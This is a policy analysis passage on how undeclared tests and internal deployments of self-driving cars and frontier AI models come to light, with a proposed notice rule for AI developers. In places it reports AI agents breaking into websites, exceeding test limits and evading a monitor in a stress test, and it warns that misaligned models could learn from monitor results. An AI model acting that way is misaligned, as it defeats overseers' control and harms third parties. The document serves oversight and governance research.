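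The reply didn't dispute the count of 27. The dispute over secrecy is partly about who knew of the tests. The site knew which models it was testing, and its published policy told users that it tested models anonymously. Users and most competitors didn't know that Meta had dozens of entries. The researchers had a stake in the matter, as the paper acknowledges, because several worked for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the same ranking.

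The developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the site's initial response, in which it stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. He thought the response skipped the main problem, that a company could test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

The published score could also belong to a different model from the one people could use. In April 2025, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version Meta had released to the public.

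The site has since changed its rules, but it still allows private testing. LMArena's revised *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly permitted companies to test multiple versions and promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), if a company releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. Arena still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the company, and its policy sets no fixed limit on private versions.

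Outsiders could detect these tests because the public could talk to the models, just as anyone could read the agents' edits to the German website. They can't ask a model "Who are you?" if only the company's employees have access to it.

### From a news story to an official inquiry

The public learned about these activities at very different speeds.

| Activity | When it took place | When the public learned the details | What determined the timing |
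|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's first tests in Arizona | From August 2016 | March 2018 | Publication of the emails after a fatal crash |
| Otto's run in Nevada | May 2016 | May 2016 from the video; November 2016 for the official warning | Otto's publicity, then a magazine investigation |
| Meta's private models | March 2025 | April 2025 | The researchers' decision to study the ranking |
| Early access to Mythos | Under way by March 2026 | March 2026 | A wrong setting and a reporter who noticed |
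| Internal models in the Axios story | Under way by November 2026 | November 2026 | The willingness of sources to talk |

How quickly these activities became public did not depend on how dangerous they were. The 19-month delay in Arizona involved cars on public roads, while the details of a competition between chatbots came out within weeks. A regulator that relies on the press can't know how long disclosure will take.

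Publishing the emails earlier might not have changed much in Arizona. If The Guardian had printed them in September 2017, officials would have had six months before the crash to ask Uber how its cars were performing. But by then the governor's office had known about the tests for a year and was still promoting the company.

Regulators sometimes act on published information. In 2017, California's DMV and Highway Patrol prepared to inspect Otto's headquarters months after an internal company document about its testing was published, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber's Driverless Truck Unit Is Under Government Investigation Following Unapproved Tests*. The June inspection led to the Level 2 classification.

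A news story is also easier for a regulator to use when it contains the facts needed to open a case about an undeclared test: which company ran it, what it tested, and when and where. Uber's email to the governor's office covered most of these facts, but Arizona had no reporting rule for Uber to break. The Axios story named two companies in a state that has reporting rules for AI, but left out the models and the dates.

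Press attention is also uneven. Most of these stories were about companies that reporters already followed closely, and Otto had advertised its own test. A little-known developer with a powerful internal model would have fewer reporters looking through its website and fewer employees who knew whom to call.

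## How often has each channel been first?

No authority publishes a detection rate for undisclosed tests of self-driving cars or AI models, and nobody knows how many such tests there have been. The closest substitute is a tally of known cases, which is not a random sample.

### The known cases

The tally includes a case if public sources show what happened and roughly when, and if it began before any responsible authority is known to have heard of it. It excludes crashes that companies reported on time.

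This rule excludes Uber's tests in Arizona, Otto's run in Nevada and the release of GPT-5.6, because officials knew about them beforehand. It also excludes the Axios story about powerful internal models, which named no model and gave no dates.

The "first channel" column shows how an authority first learned of each test or, if no authority is known to have learned separately from the public, how the public learned. The first six cases concern vehicles and the other 11 concern AI models.

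| Case | What was undeclared | First channel | Who learned | Delay | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in San Francisco, 2016 | Tests without a permit | Uber, at a meeting | California DMV | At least 12 days | DMV revoked 16 registrations |
| Otto's trucks in California, 2016 | Tests of possibly autonomous trucks | City of Palo Alto | California DMV | Unknown | Inspection, then a Level 2 classification |
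| Stalled driverless cars, by 2023 | Stops in traffic | News and social media | California DMV | Unknown | New reporting duty in 2026 |
| Cruise's crash, 2023 | The dragging of a pedestrian | Unclear | California DMV | Unclear | Loss of driverless permits |
| Tesla's late reports, by 2025 | More than 120 crashes | Tesla's mandatory reports | NHTSA | Often several months | Audit, no published result |
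| Tesla crash with four deaths, by 2025 | A possibly reportable crash | Press | NHTSA | Unknown | Questions to Tesla |
| Microsoft's test in India, 2022 | Use of an unreleased GPT-4 | Former OpenAI employee | Public | 19 months | None known |
| Meta's private models, 2025 | Dozens of entries on a ranking | Outside researchers | Public | About a month | Site changed its rules |
| Early access to Claude Mythos, 2026 | A limited release | Press, from exposed files | Public | Unknown | None known |
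| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | An attack by OpenAI's models | The victim | Law enforcement | Days | State and European inquiries |
| Anthropic's breaches, 2026 | Four break-ins during tests | Anthropic | Public | Up to eight months | Questions from the European Commission |
| OpenAI's breach in an Irregular test, 2026 | An attack on a real website | OpenAI | Public | Unclear | None known |
| Meta's breach in an Irregular test, 2026 | A break-in during a test | Meta | Public | Unclear | None known |
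| Google's breaches, 2026 | Break-ins at three companies | Press | Public | About four months | None known |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, 2026 | Actions beyond the test's limits | The institute's monitoring | The institute | Up to three days | Containment within about an hour |
| German website, 2026 | Thousands of edits by OpenAI's agents | Outside researchers | Public | Up to four months | European investigation |
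| OpenAI's RubyGems incident, by September 2026 | A security incident | Unclear | EU AI Office | Unclear | AI Office contacted OpenAI |

The first channels add up as follows.

| First channel | Vehicles | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or register | 0 | 0 |
| Mandatory report | 1 | 0 |
| Company's voluntary statement | 1 | 3 |
| Victim | 0 | 1 |
| Another public body or a government tester | 1 | 1 |
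| Press, social media or outside researchers | 2 | 4 |
| Whistleblower | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

The press, social media and outside researchers came first in about a third of the cases in each group. That is more than any other channel, but there are too few cases to rank the channels. If someone at the DMV read the early newspaper reports about Uber before the company's meeting with the department, these sources would have come first in three of the six vehicle cases.

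The totals also depend on what is treated as one case. Tesla's late reports are a single row, but they cover more than 120 crashes. If each crash were a separate case, mandatory reports would have come first in at least 120 of 125 vehicle cases, unless NHTSA had already heard of some of the crashes elsewhere. The breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google came from what Irregular calls one issue. If they were a single case, there would be eight AI cases instead of 11, and only one would have come to light through a developer's voluntary statement.

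### What the tally leaves out

Outsiders can easily count cases that reach the press but find it almost impossible to count confidential notices. Suppose California first learned of five internal models from developers' confidential risk summaries in 2026. Mandatory reports would then have come first in five of 16 AI cases, but the published tally would still show them coming first in none of 11.

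Press coverage is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AV incidents in the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The correlation between the two series was only about 0.12. The database had 75 AV incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and more than half of the months had none. Abraham and colleagues warn that the database under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones.

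The tally also doesn't capture deterrence, because it leaves out tests that companies declare for fear of getting caught. The zero for permits is therefore weak evidence against permits.

The true delays are probably also longer than the known ones, because the cases that take longest to emerge are still hidden. Microsoft's test in India took 19 months to become public. At that pace, a similar test in November 2026 would become public in June 2028. Even the AV incidents in the media database took an average of 170 days to be reported.

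### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Comparing two incomplete lists of events is one way to estimate how many events nobody has found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning works for crashes. Suppose company reports contain 20 crashes, police records contain 15, and 10 are in both. The police recorded half of the crashes the company reported. If they also recorded half of all crashes, their 15 records imply a total of about 30.

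In general, if the lists contain *a* and *b* events and *m* events are in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different crashes, so about five of the estimated 30 are on neither. The company reported 20, or about 67% of the estimated total. Because the lists are so short, chance affects the estimate a lot. Nine matches would give a total of 33, and 11 would give 27.

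The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every event is equally likely to appear on a given list. These are the assumptions that fail most often, according to a review cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash records.

For example, suppose 30 crashes happen on busy streets, where the company reports two-thirds and the police independently record half. This produces the lists above. If another 30 crashes happen on empty roads at night and neither the company nor the police notice them, the lists don't change. The estimate is still 30, but the true total is 60 and the company has reported only a third.

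Real cases are usually less extreme, but the estimated total is still too low whenever the same events tend to be missing from both lists. The overlap then consists mostly of conspicuous events and is larger than it would be by chance, and dividing by a larger overlap gives a lower total. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) notes that the two-list method often fails in this way in public health and demography.

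Lists can also be linked because one source informs another. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian records, notes that if the police and labour inspectors hear of a death at work, the doctor who fills in the death certificate probably does too. A carmaker that learns of a crash from a police officer and then reports it to NHTSA creates the same kind of link.

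The estimated total could also be too high. If the police tended not to record crashes that the company had already promised to report, the overlap between police and company records would be too small. For self-driving cars, an underestimate seems more likely, because a serious crash attracts the attention of both the police and the company.

A regulator can test how much this matters by assuming different degrees of dependence. In the example, the police recorded 10 of the 20 crashes that the company reported, so the odds of a police record for those crashes were 1 to 1. Suppose the odds were a third as high for crashes that the company did not report. The police recorded five of those, so they would have missed 15. The total would rise to 40, and the company's coverage would fall to 50%.

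*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes a check of this kind on an estimate of casualties. Weak dependence between the lists hardly changed the estimate, and strong dependence raised it by less than a factor of ten. With an estimate that accurate, a regulator could tell whether hidden events number in the dozens or the thousands, but would not have enough evidence to fine a particular company.

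A third list helps because two lists alone aren't enough to estimate how strongly they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used this method, strongly recommends at least three sources. For car crashes, the third list might come from hospital records or insurance claims.

### Would it work for cars and AI models?

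NHTSA and the police keep separate lists of crashes, with different thresholds for inclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes a study of 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged. Researchers judged that only 22% were serious enough for a police report. Most of the others would be missing from police records even if the police recorded every crash they should, so an analyst should compare only crashes that meet both thresholds.

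NHTSA also warns that several reports may describe the same crash, and that it can't always match them. Missed matches would inflate the estimate. If an analyst failed to recognise two of the ten shared crashes in the example, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 37.5.

Police records aren't complete for serious crashes either. Researchers in New Zealand, cited in *Counting the Uncounted*, found that police had recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants admitted to hospital after crashes. The method can still be used, because it is designed for incomplete lists, but a regulator can't treat the police list as complete and just look for what the company left out.

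News reports can serve as one of the lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compares official death records for 2015 with a list of police killings that the news media compiled. The official records gave the right cause for about 45% of the deaths that researchers could match. A regulator could compare its crash reports with press reports in the same way, although both tend to miss minor crashes.

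Hardly any lists of internal AI models exist to compare. Police don't keep records of models, and victims can report only the ones that attack them. Suppose developers named 12 models in their summaries and employees separately told the state about two others. With no overlap between the two lists, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. The employees' reports would prove that the summaries were incomplete, but not how many models they left out.

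### Two fields with better data

American employers must report a work-related amputation to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) or its state counterpart within 24 hours. In Michigan, hospitals separately report the amputations they treat, so employers' reports can be checked against the hospitals'.

*Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman) matched employers' and hospitals' reports of amputations from 2016 to 2018. Employers had reported 575 amputations and hospitals 1,153, including 362 reported by both. Of the 1,366 known cases, employers had reported 42%.

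The simple formula gives 575 × 1,153 / 362, or about 1,831 amputations, so about 465 were missing from both lists. Reilly and colleagues used a statistical model and got the same estimate of the number missing, with a 95% confidence interval of 370 to 561. Employers had reported only about 31% of the estimated total. The true share could be lower if minor amputations tended to be missing from both lists.

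Employers also fail to report many other severe injuries. *Evaluation of the Characteristics of Workers Injured on the Job Requiring Hospitalization* (Rosenman, Reilly and Wang, 2022) found that Michigan employers reported about 44% of the injuries and illnesses that put workers in hospital. *Employer compliance with OSHA requirements for immediate reporting of severe injuries* (Abasilim, Forst and colleagues, 2025) found that Illinois employers reported 39.7% of non-fatal injuries between 2017 and 2023. The rate did not change significantly in those seven years, so employers did not simply need time to get used to the rule.

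Mandatory reporting of severe workplace injuries was often the first channel, even though it was badly incomplete. Employers across the country reported 23,282 severe injuries from January 2015 to April 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018). After the first year, OSHA estimated that employers were failing to report about half of severe injuries, but it also concluded that in most cases it would never have found the hazards without the reporting rule.

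Clinical trials provide a second comparison. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to submit their results to a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of these trials, late for 23% and not at all for 36%.

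More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the reporting duty very probably covers, in an internal analysis (FDA, 2026). Compliance may have improved, but the two analyses selected trials differently. The agency can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day, but its website shows no such fines in the past five years, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

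These figures are a good reason not to assume that companies will report something just because the law requires it. But they can't be applied directly to undeclared tests of cars or AI models, because researchers could calculate them only by comparing the reports with other records. Hospitals treat injured workers whether or not the employer reports the injury, and the trials were already on the register when their results fell due. The trials are therefore more like the crashes Tesla reported late than like a model that no authority has heard of.

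The companies are different too. Michigan employers with at least 250 workers reported 68% of known amputations, compared with 18% for those with ten or fewer. Sponsors of many trials also complied far more often than small sponsors did. Frontier developers are few and rich, and they have many lawyers, so they are unlikely to miss a deadline through ignorance of the law.

But an amputation is much easier to recognise than a critical safety incident, for which a developer may have to decide whether its model deceived anyone and how much that raised the risk of a catastrophe. In Illinois, employers reported 40% of injuries but only 25% of work-related illnesses, whose cause is often harder to establish. AI developers will probably file documents with a fixed due date more reliably than they report events that someone must first judge to be serious.

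## What would a frontier developer have to notify, and when?

A duty to notify authorities about AI models will work best if it depends on events that a company can recognise without much judgement.

Under a notice requirement, a developer tells an authority about a model but doesn't have to wait for approval. The most workable version would probably apply to developers that spend heavily on AI research. They would file a one-page notice before first using a new model for real work inside the company, and again after a material change or 90 days, whichever came sooner.

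### Which developers and models?

The three states' threshold for training computation, 10^26 operations, now looks too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

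The largest Claude models may still exceed the threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Mythos and Fable used more.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the rules because of the higher threshold. The threshold can only be part of the explanation, because the break-in didn't fit SB 53's definition of an incident either.

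David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the computation associated with leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his earlier warning that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Kaplan's figure, published four days after Sacks made the comparison with leading models, weakens that comparison, because a Claude model just under 10^26 operations is less than ten times the proposed threshold. The concern about cost is harder to dismiss, since more start-ups will reach 10^25 as computing gets cheaper.

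Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, training becomes ten times as efficient in about 53 months (16 × log₂(10)), so lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset less than five years of efficiency gains.

A threshold based on what a model can do would not age in this way. But a company can't know whether a model is above such a threshold until it has trained and tested it, and it could avoid the rule by testing the model badly. The threshold could use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements.

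Loss alone would be a poor way to decide which models to cover. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. Anthropic would instead combine a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Officials could use these measures to choose which models to examine more closely, but the measures are too open to dispute to determine whether a company has to file at all.

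Revenue is easier to establish. SB 53 has lighter rules for frontier developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, this distinction was a late change to the bill. The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory from the stricter rules if it keeps its models to itself and sells nothing. Spending on AI research would be a better test. The table applies four possible rules to hypothetical developers.

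| Developer | Largest model | Revenue a year | Research spending a year | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^25 and $500 million revenue | 10^25 and $500 million research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient public laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $10 billion | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
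| Laboratory that sells nothing | 8 × 10^25 | None | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $10 million | $60 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The last rule gives the most sensible result. Companies might try to avoid it by calling research something else or dividing it among subsidiaries, so the rule should count the whole corporate group's spending, including computing costs. It would still not cover a start-up with an unusually dangerous model. The authority could have the power to add such a company by name, but it would first have to hear about the model from someone else.

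### Which event should trigger a notice?

The earliest option is to require notice at the start of training. This would give officials months of warning, but nobody would yet know what the model could do, and some training runs fail. It would also reveal valuable business information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the existence of a new training run, well before release, as an example of what competitors could learn from disclosures. A government would need notice this early if it wanted the power to stop dangerous training, but not if it only wanted to know which models are in use.

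A company can keep training a model for as long as it uses it, so training may have no clear end date. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its development. A notice due at the end of training would have come after staff were already using the model for a lot of work.

First internal use is a better trigger because that is when a model can first affect the company's code and research, and it doesn't depend on plans for a launch. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose that companies prepare a system card (a description of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) before internal deployment and share it with selected staff and relevant government agencies. They also want companies to test models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend) before staff start to use them.

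Some companies already have a suitable point at which to file. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely within the company, according to Charnock and colleagues. Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set up a team and a board to oversee internal deployments. The board's decision would give the company a definite filing deadline.

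Another option is to require notice when someone outside the company first gets access to the model. Companies can easily identify this date, and many already write a report around then. But a model that stays inside the company would never trigger a notice. Outside access should therefore only require a company to update an earlier notice, or to file one if it skipped internal use.

The same should apply to anonymous public trials, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India or Meta's private models on Chatbot Arena. Users can't react to a model in an informed way if they don't know what it is, so the authority has more reason to know. A separate notice for each of Meta's dozens of entries would be mostly paperwork. One notice could cover a family of similar versions if the developer stated how many there were and described the most capable one.

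After the first notice, officials need updates. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but a model can change a lot in three months. Requiring a report after each significant change gives officials fresher information but lets the company decide which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues propose combining the two, with a report due after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

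Anthropic's recent models give an idea of how often a company might file. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. If staff used all three for real work, Anthropic would have filed three first notices in four months, plus updates, which a company of its size could manage.

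### How to define internal deployment and material change

A notification rule needs a more exact trigger than SB 53's undefined word "extensively".

Charnock and colleagues object to definitions that cover only models used exclusively inside the company, because a company may also sell a model it relies on for sensitive work. They focus on "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. Examples are writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models.

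Their approach is better for a notice. A public model may have more freedom inside the company than any customer would give it, and officials would know nothing about that from the public version. One possible wording is:

> *Internal deployment* means letting any version of a covered model do work that the developer relies on, or giving it permission to change the developer's code, data, training runs or security systems. This applies whether or not people outside the company can also use the model. A test does not count if its only purpose is to measure the model and the model cannot reach any system outside the test.

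The last condition is there because OpenAI's agents were in training or tests when they got onto the internet in 2026. Under this wording, the exemption for tests would have ended as soon as the agents could reach outside systems, even though OpenAI hadn't meant to let them. OpenAI would still have had to notice that the agents had this access.

For updates, the wording could be:

> *Material change* means any change or combination of small changes since the last notice after which the model (a) scores at least ten percentage points higher on a test in that notice, or fails half as many of that test's tasks; (b) does a new kind of work, receives new permissions or runs unsupervised for twice as long; or (c) has weaker safeguards than the notice describes.

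Suppose ten engineers try out a new model for three weeks. They give it old programming problems, compare its answers with the known solutions and throw the results away. The company doesn't have to file for this because it is a test. In the second week, one engineer likes the model's solution to a current problem and adds it to the company's software. The company now relies on the model's work, so it should have filed before the engineer did this.

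A single engineer could therefore put the company in breach by accident. A company could avoid this by filing before the trial began or by blocking the model from the software. Either would be reasonable, though the rule should let a company correct an honest mistake within a few days without a fine. The rule could instead apply only above a minimum number of users, but ten engineers could give a model more access than 1,000 office workers would.

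Suppose a company updates its coding model every night. The model initially passes 90% of the tasks on a test, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points, so no single update looks important. After 50 nights the model passes 95% and fails half as many tasks as before, so the company has to file. A rule that required a ten-point gain would not have applied until the model passed every task.

Now suppose that on the 20th night the company also extends the model's unsupervised runs from four hours to 12. The test score has barely changed, but the model can do far more before anyone checks it. The company has to file immediately under part (b) of the definition.

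Part (a) has a weakness, because a company could choose a test on which its model is unlikely to improve. The authority should choose at least one of the tests itself and replace it when models get close to full marks. Charnock and colleagues suggest two public tests, RE-Bench for AI research and SWE-Bench Pro for programming, but warn that the most capable models may be approaching the maximum score on both.

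### What a notice should contain

Charnock and colleagues divide the information into four categories. They also consider how disclosure could harm the developer or help an attacker, and how to reduce those risks.

| Category | Example | Risk of disclosure | Way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far the model surpasses public ones at hacking | Competitors learn the company's research strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
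| Usage | The model's tasks and how long it works without supervision | Competitors learn how the company automates its research | Publish only broad kinds of task |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the model and tests its safeguards | Attackers or the model itself learn how to get around the safeguards | Send details through secure channels and publish a redacted version |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, and who has access | The company looks bad, or avoids investigating itself so that it has nothing bad to report | Keep detailed reviews confidential |

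The risk in the last row usually gets too little attention. A company that must disclose every fault it finds in its monitoring has a reason to look less hard. Officials could reduce this problem by asking what tests the company ran as well as what it found. A company that ran no tests would then look worse than one that ran many and found some faults.

Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four questions for developers:

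- Which worrying behaviours do you monitor, and how will you respond to them?
- How do the internal model's capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

These are good questions for an official who already knows which models a company uses. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active internal deployments and how long each had lasted, but gave these lower priority. A notification system should ask for them first, because the authority's main problem is not knowing which models exist.

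Anthropic has shown that developers can supply some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of the company's own figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

### A sample notice

This notice is about the fictional model that finished training on 10 January 2028 and that its developer began using on 24 January. The names and results are also fictional.

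| **Notice of internal deployment** | **Filed 21 January 2028** |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Larkmoor AI; Tern 4 |
| Reason for notice | First internal deployment, on 24 January |
| Other models in internal use | Tern 3, since March 2027 |
| Training computation | 3 × 10^26 operations |
| **Capabilities** | |
| Relation to public models | Successor to Tern 3, which is on sale |
| AI research test | Tern 4 completes 71% of tasks; Tern 3 completes 52% |
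| Hacking test | Tern 4 breaks into 38% of practice networks; Tern 3 breaks into 19% |
| **Usage** | |
| Tasks | Writing code; running experiments that staff have chosen |
| Longest unsupervised run | 8 hours |
| Human review | Engineers read every change to training code and a tenth of other changes |
| **Safety mitigations** | |
| Monitoring | A second model checks every action and alerts security staff |
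| Stress test | In 200 trials, staff told Tern 4 to hide a forbidden action; the monitor missed 14 |
| Known gap | Staff have not tested the monitor on runs longer than 2 hours |
| **Governance** | |
| Access | About 400 engineers in San Francisco, New York and Dublin |
| Forbidden uses | Changing its own weights; starting training runs; reading customer data |
| Response to an alert | Security staff stop the model and investigate before restarting it |
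| Next notice | After a material change, or by 20 April 2028 |
| Signed by | Chief safety officer, with a telephone number that someone answers at all hours |

California would receive this notice on 21 January. Under its current rules, it might not hear of the model until it receives a summary on 31 March, 70 days later.

An official could act on the notice the same day. Larkmoor lets the model work alone for eight hours but has tested its monitor only on runs of up to two hours. The official could telephone the company and ask it to shorten the runs until it has finished testing the monitor. The company could refuse, because the notice is not a permit, but it would then have a written record of the warning.

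The stress test also gives the official a rough idea of how much to trust the monitor, which missed 14 of 200 hidden actions, or 7%. If the model attempted 20 such actions and the monitor's mistakes were independent, the monitor would have about a 23% chance (0.93^20) of catching all of them and an almost 100% chance of catching at least one. It is therefore much better at showing that something is wrong than at preventing every forbidden action.

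A thief could make the same calculation, which is a good reason to keep the stress-test result out of the public version. Charnock and colleagues mention that misaligned models could use such information too, and a published notice might end up in a later model's training data.

### Cost, delay and false assurance

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of the reports they propose to come at the start, when developers build an inventory of internal models and set up a process, but they did not estimate the amount. The inventory is probably worth having anyway, because a company that can't list its internal models is unlikely to be supervising them well.

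As a rough guide, suppose a notice takes 40 hours of staff time and a developer files ten a year. Filing would then take 400 hours, less than a quarter of one employee's working year. If 15 developers did this, the authority would receive 150 notices a year. At two days each, reading them would take 300 working days, which is too much for one official but manageable for two. The cost of filing would be trivial for a company that spends $500 million a year on research, but it would matter much more to the start-up in the earlier table.

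A more serious objection is that the duty to file could delay research. Engineers might have to wait while colleagues ran the tests and lawyers checked the wording, even though the duty itself imposes no waiting period. The rule could avoid most of this delay by letting a company write "not yet tested" in its first notice and supply the result in the next. That would also tell officials which tests the company hadn't run. The company shouldn't be able to give that answer twice for the same test.

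The Reason Foundation worries that SB 53's quarterly summaries could become "a mere administrative formality". Notices could too, especially if companies had to file full ones when nothing had changed. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to make the depth of a report depend on how much capability or risk has increased since the last one. If nothing had changed after 90 days, one signed sentence would be enough.

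Notices could also give officials and the public too much confidence, because precise figures look reliable even when they all come from the company. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the warning in California's expert report of June 2025 that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. This seems too optimistic. A false statement about an internal model is risky for a company only if someone is likely to discover it, which is unlikely unless regulators can check. Until they can, they should treat a notice as the company's unverified claim.

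*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The title refers to the approach behind SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what the companies say.

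Singer, Ziosi and colleagues don't think regulation should stop at SB 53, but they see a case for gathering evidence before adding stricter rules. Acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, though waiting too long could leave society exposed. A notice fits this approach fairly well because it gives the state evidence without letting it block a model. Successive notices would also help officials track automated research by showing whether models were running experiments for longer and with less human review.

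They also say California has to decide early how to sort incident reports, and it would need to do the same for notices. An official with 150 notices should start with those about models that have gained new permissions or run for longer than the company has tested.

### Who should receive a notice?

A large developer may deal with three states, federal agencies, the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. Sending the full notice to all of them would make it harder for one unresponsive office to keep a warning from being acted on, but it would also create more copies to steal. If each copy had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with one recipient and about 10% (1 − 0.98^5) with five.

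A collection of notices from every developer would be more useful to a spy than any single notice, because it would show which company had the best hacking model and whose monitoring was weakest. The authority can reduce the damage from a theft by collecting less information. Notices should never contain model weights, passwords or the technical design of a monitor. Officials who need such details could read them on the developer's premises.

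A sensible compromise would be to give one authority the full page and send every other authority with a legal interest a short version containing the developer's name, a code name for the model, the date of first use, the reason for the notice and an emergency contact. The emergency contact would also help with another of Stix and colleagues' proposals, that companies and governments plan jointly for a disaster that gets past the usual safeguards.

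Choosing that one authority is difficult. Cal OES already receives confidential summaries under SB 53, and most of the notice would fit into the same system. A federal agency such as CAISI would have more technical expertise and better access to classified information about threats. But the federal government has already used its knowledge of unreleased models to restrict who gets them, so developers may fear that a duty to notify will become a duty to get permission. California could start with Cal OES and let it ask CAISI for help with particular models. If Congress later created a federal duty to notify, a single national form would save everyone work.

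The White House reportedly objected to British testers seeing new models first, so it might also object to developers notifying foreign authorities. It might object less to the short version of the notice, which would not give anyone access to a model. The EU AI Office has a stronger claim to the full notice when a company uses a model in Europe, as Larkmoor does in Dublin.

Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies energy and better security in return for transparency about internal systems. This might persuade some developers to file before any law required it, but it would not tempt a company that already had enough energy and security.

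### What should the public see?

California's public-records exemption for summaries of internal risk would presumably also cover notices. If the notices were completely secret, outside researchers couldn't point out mistakes in them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether any of its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

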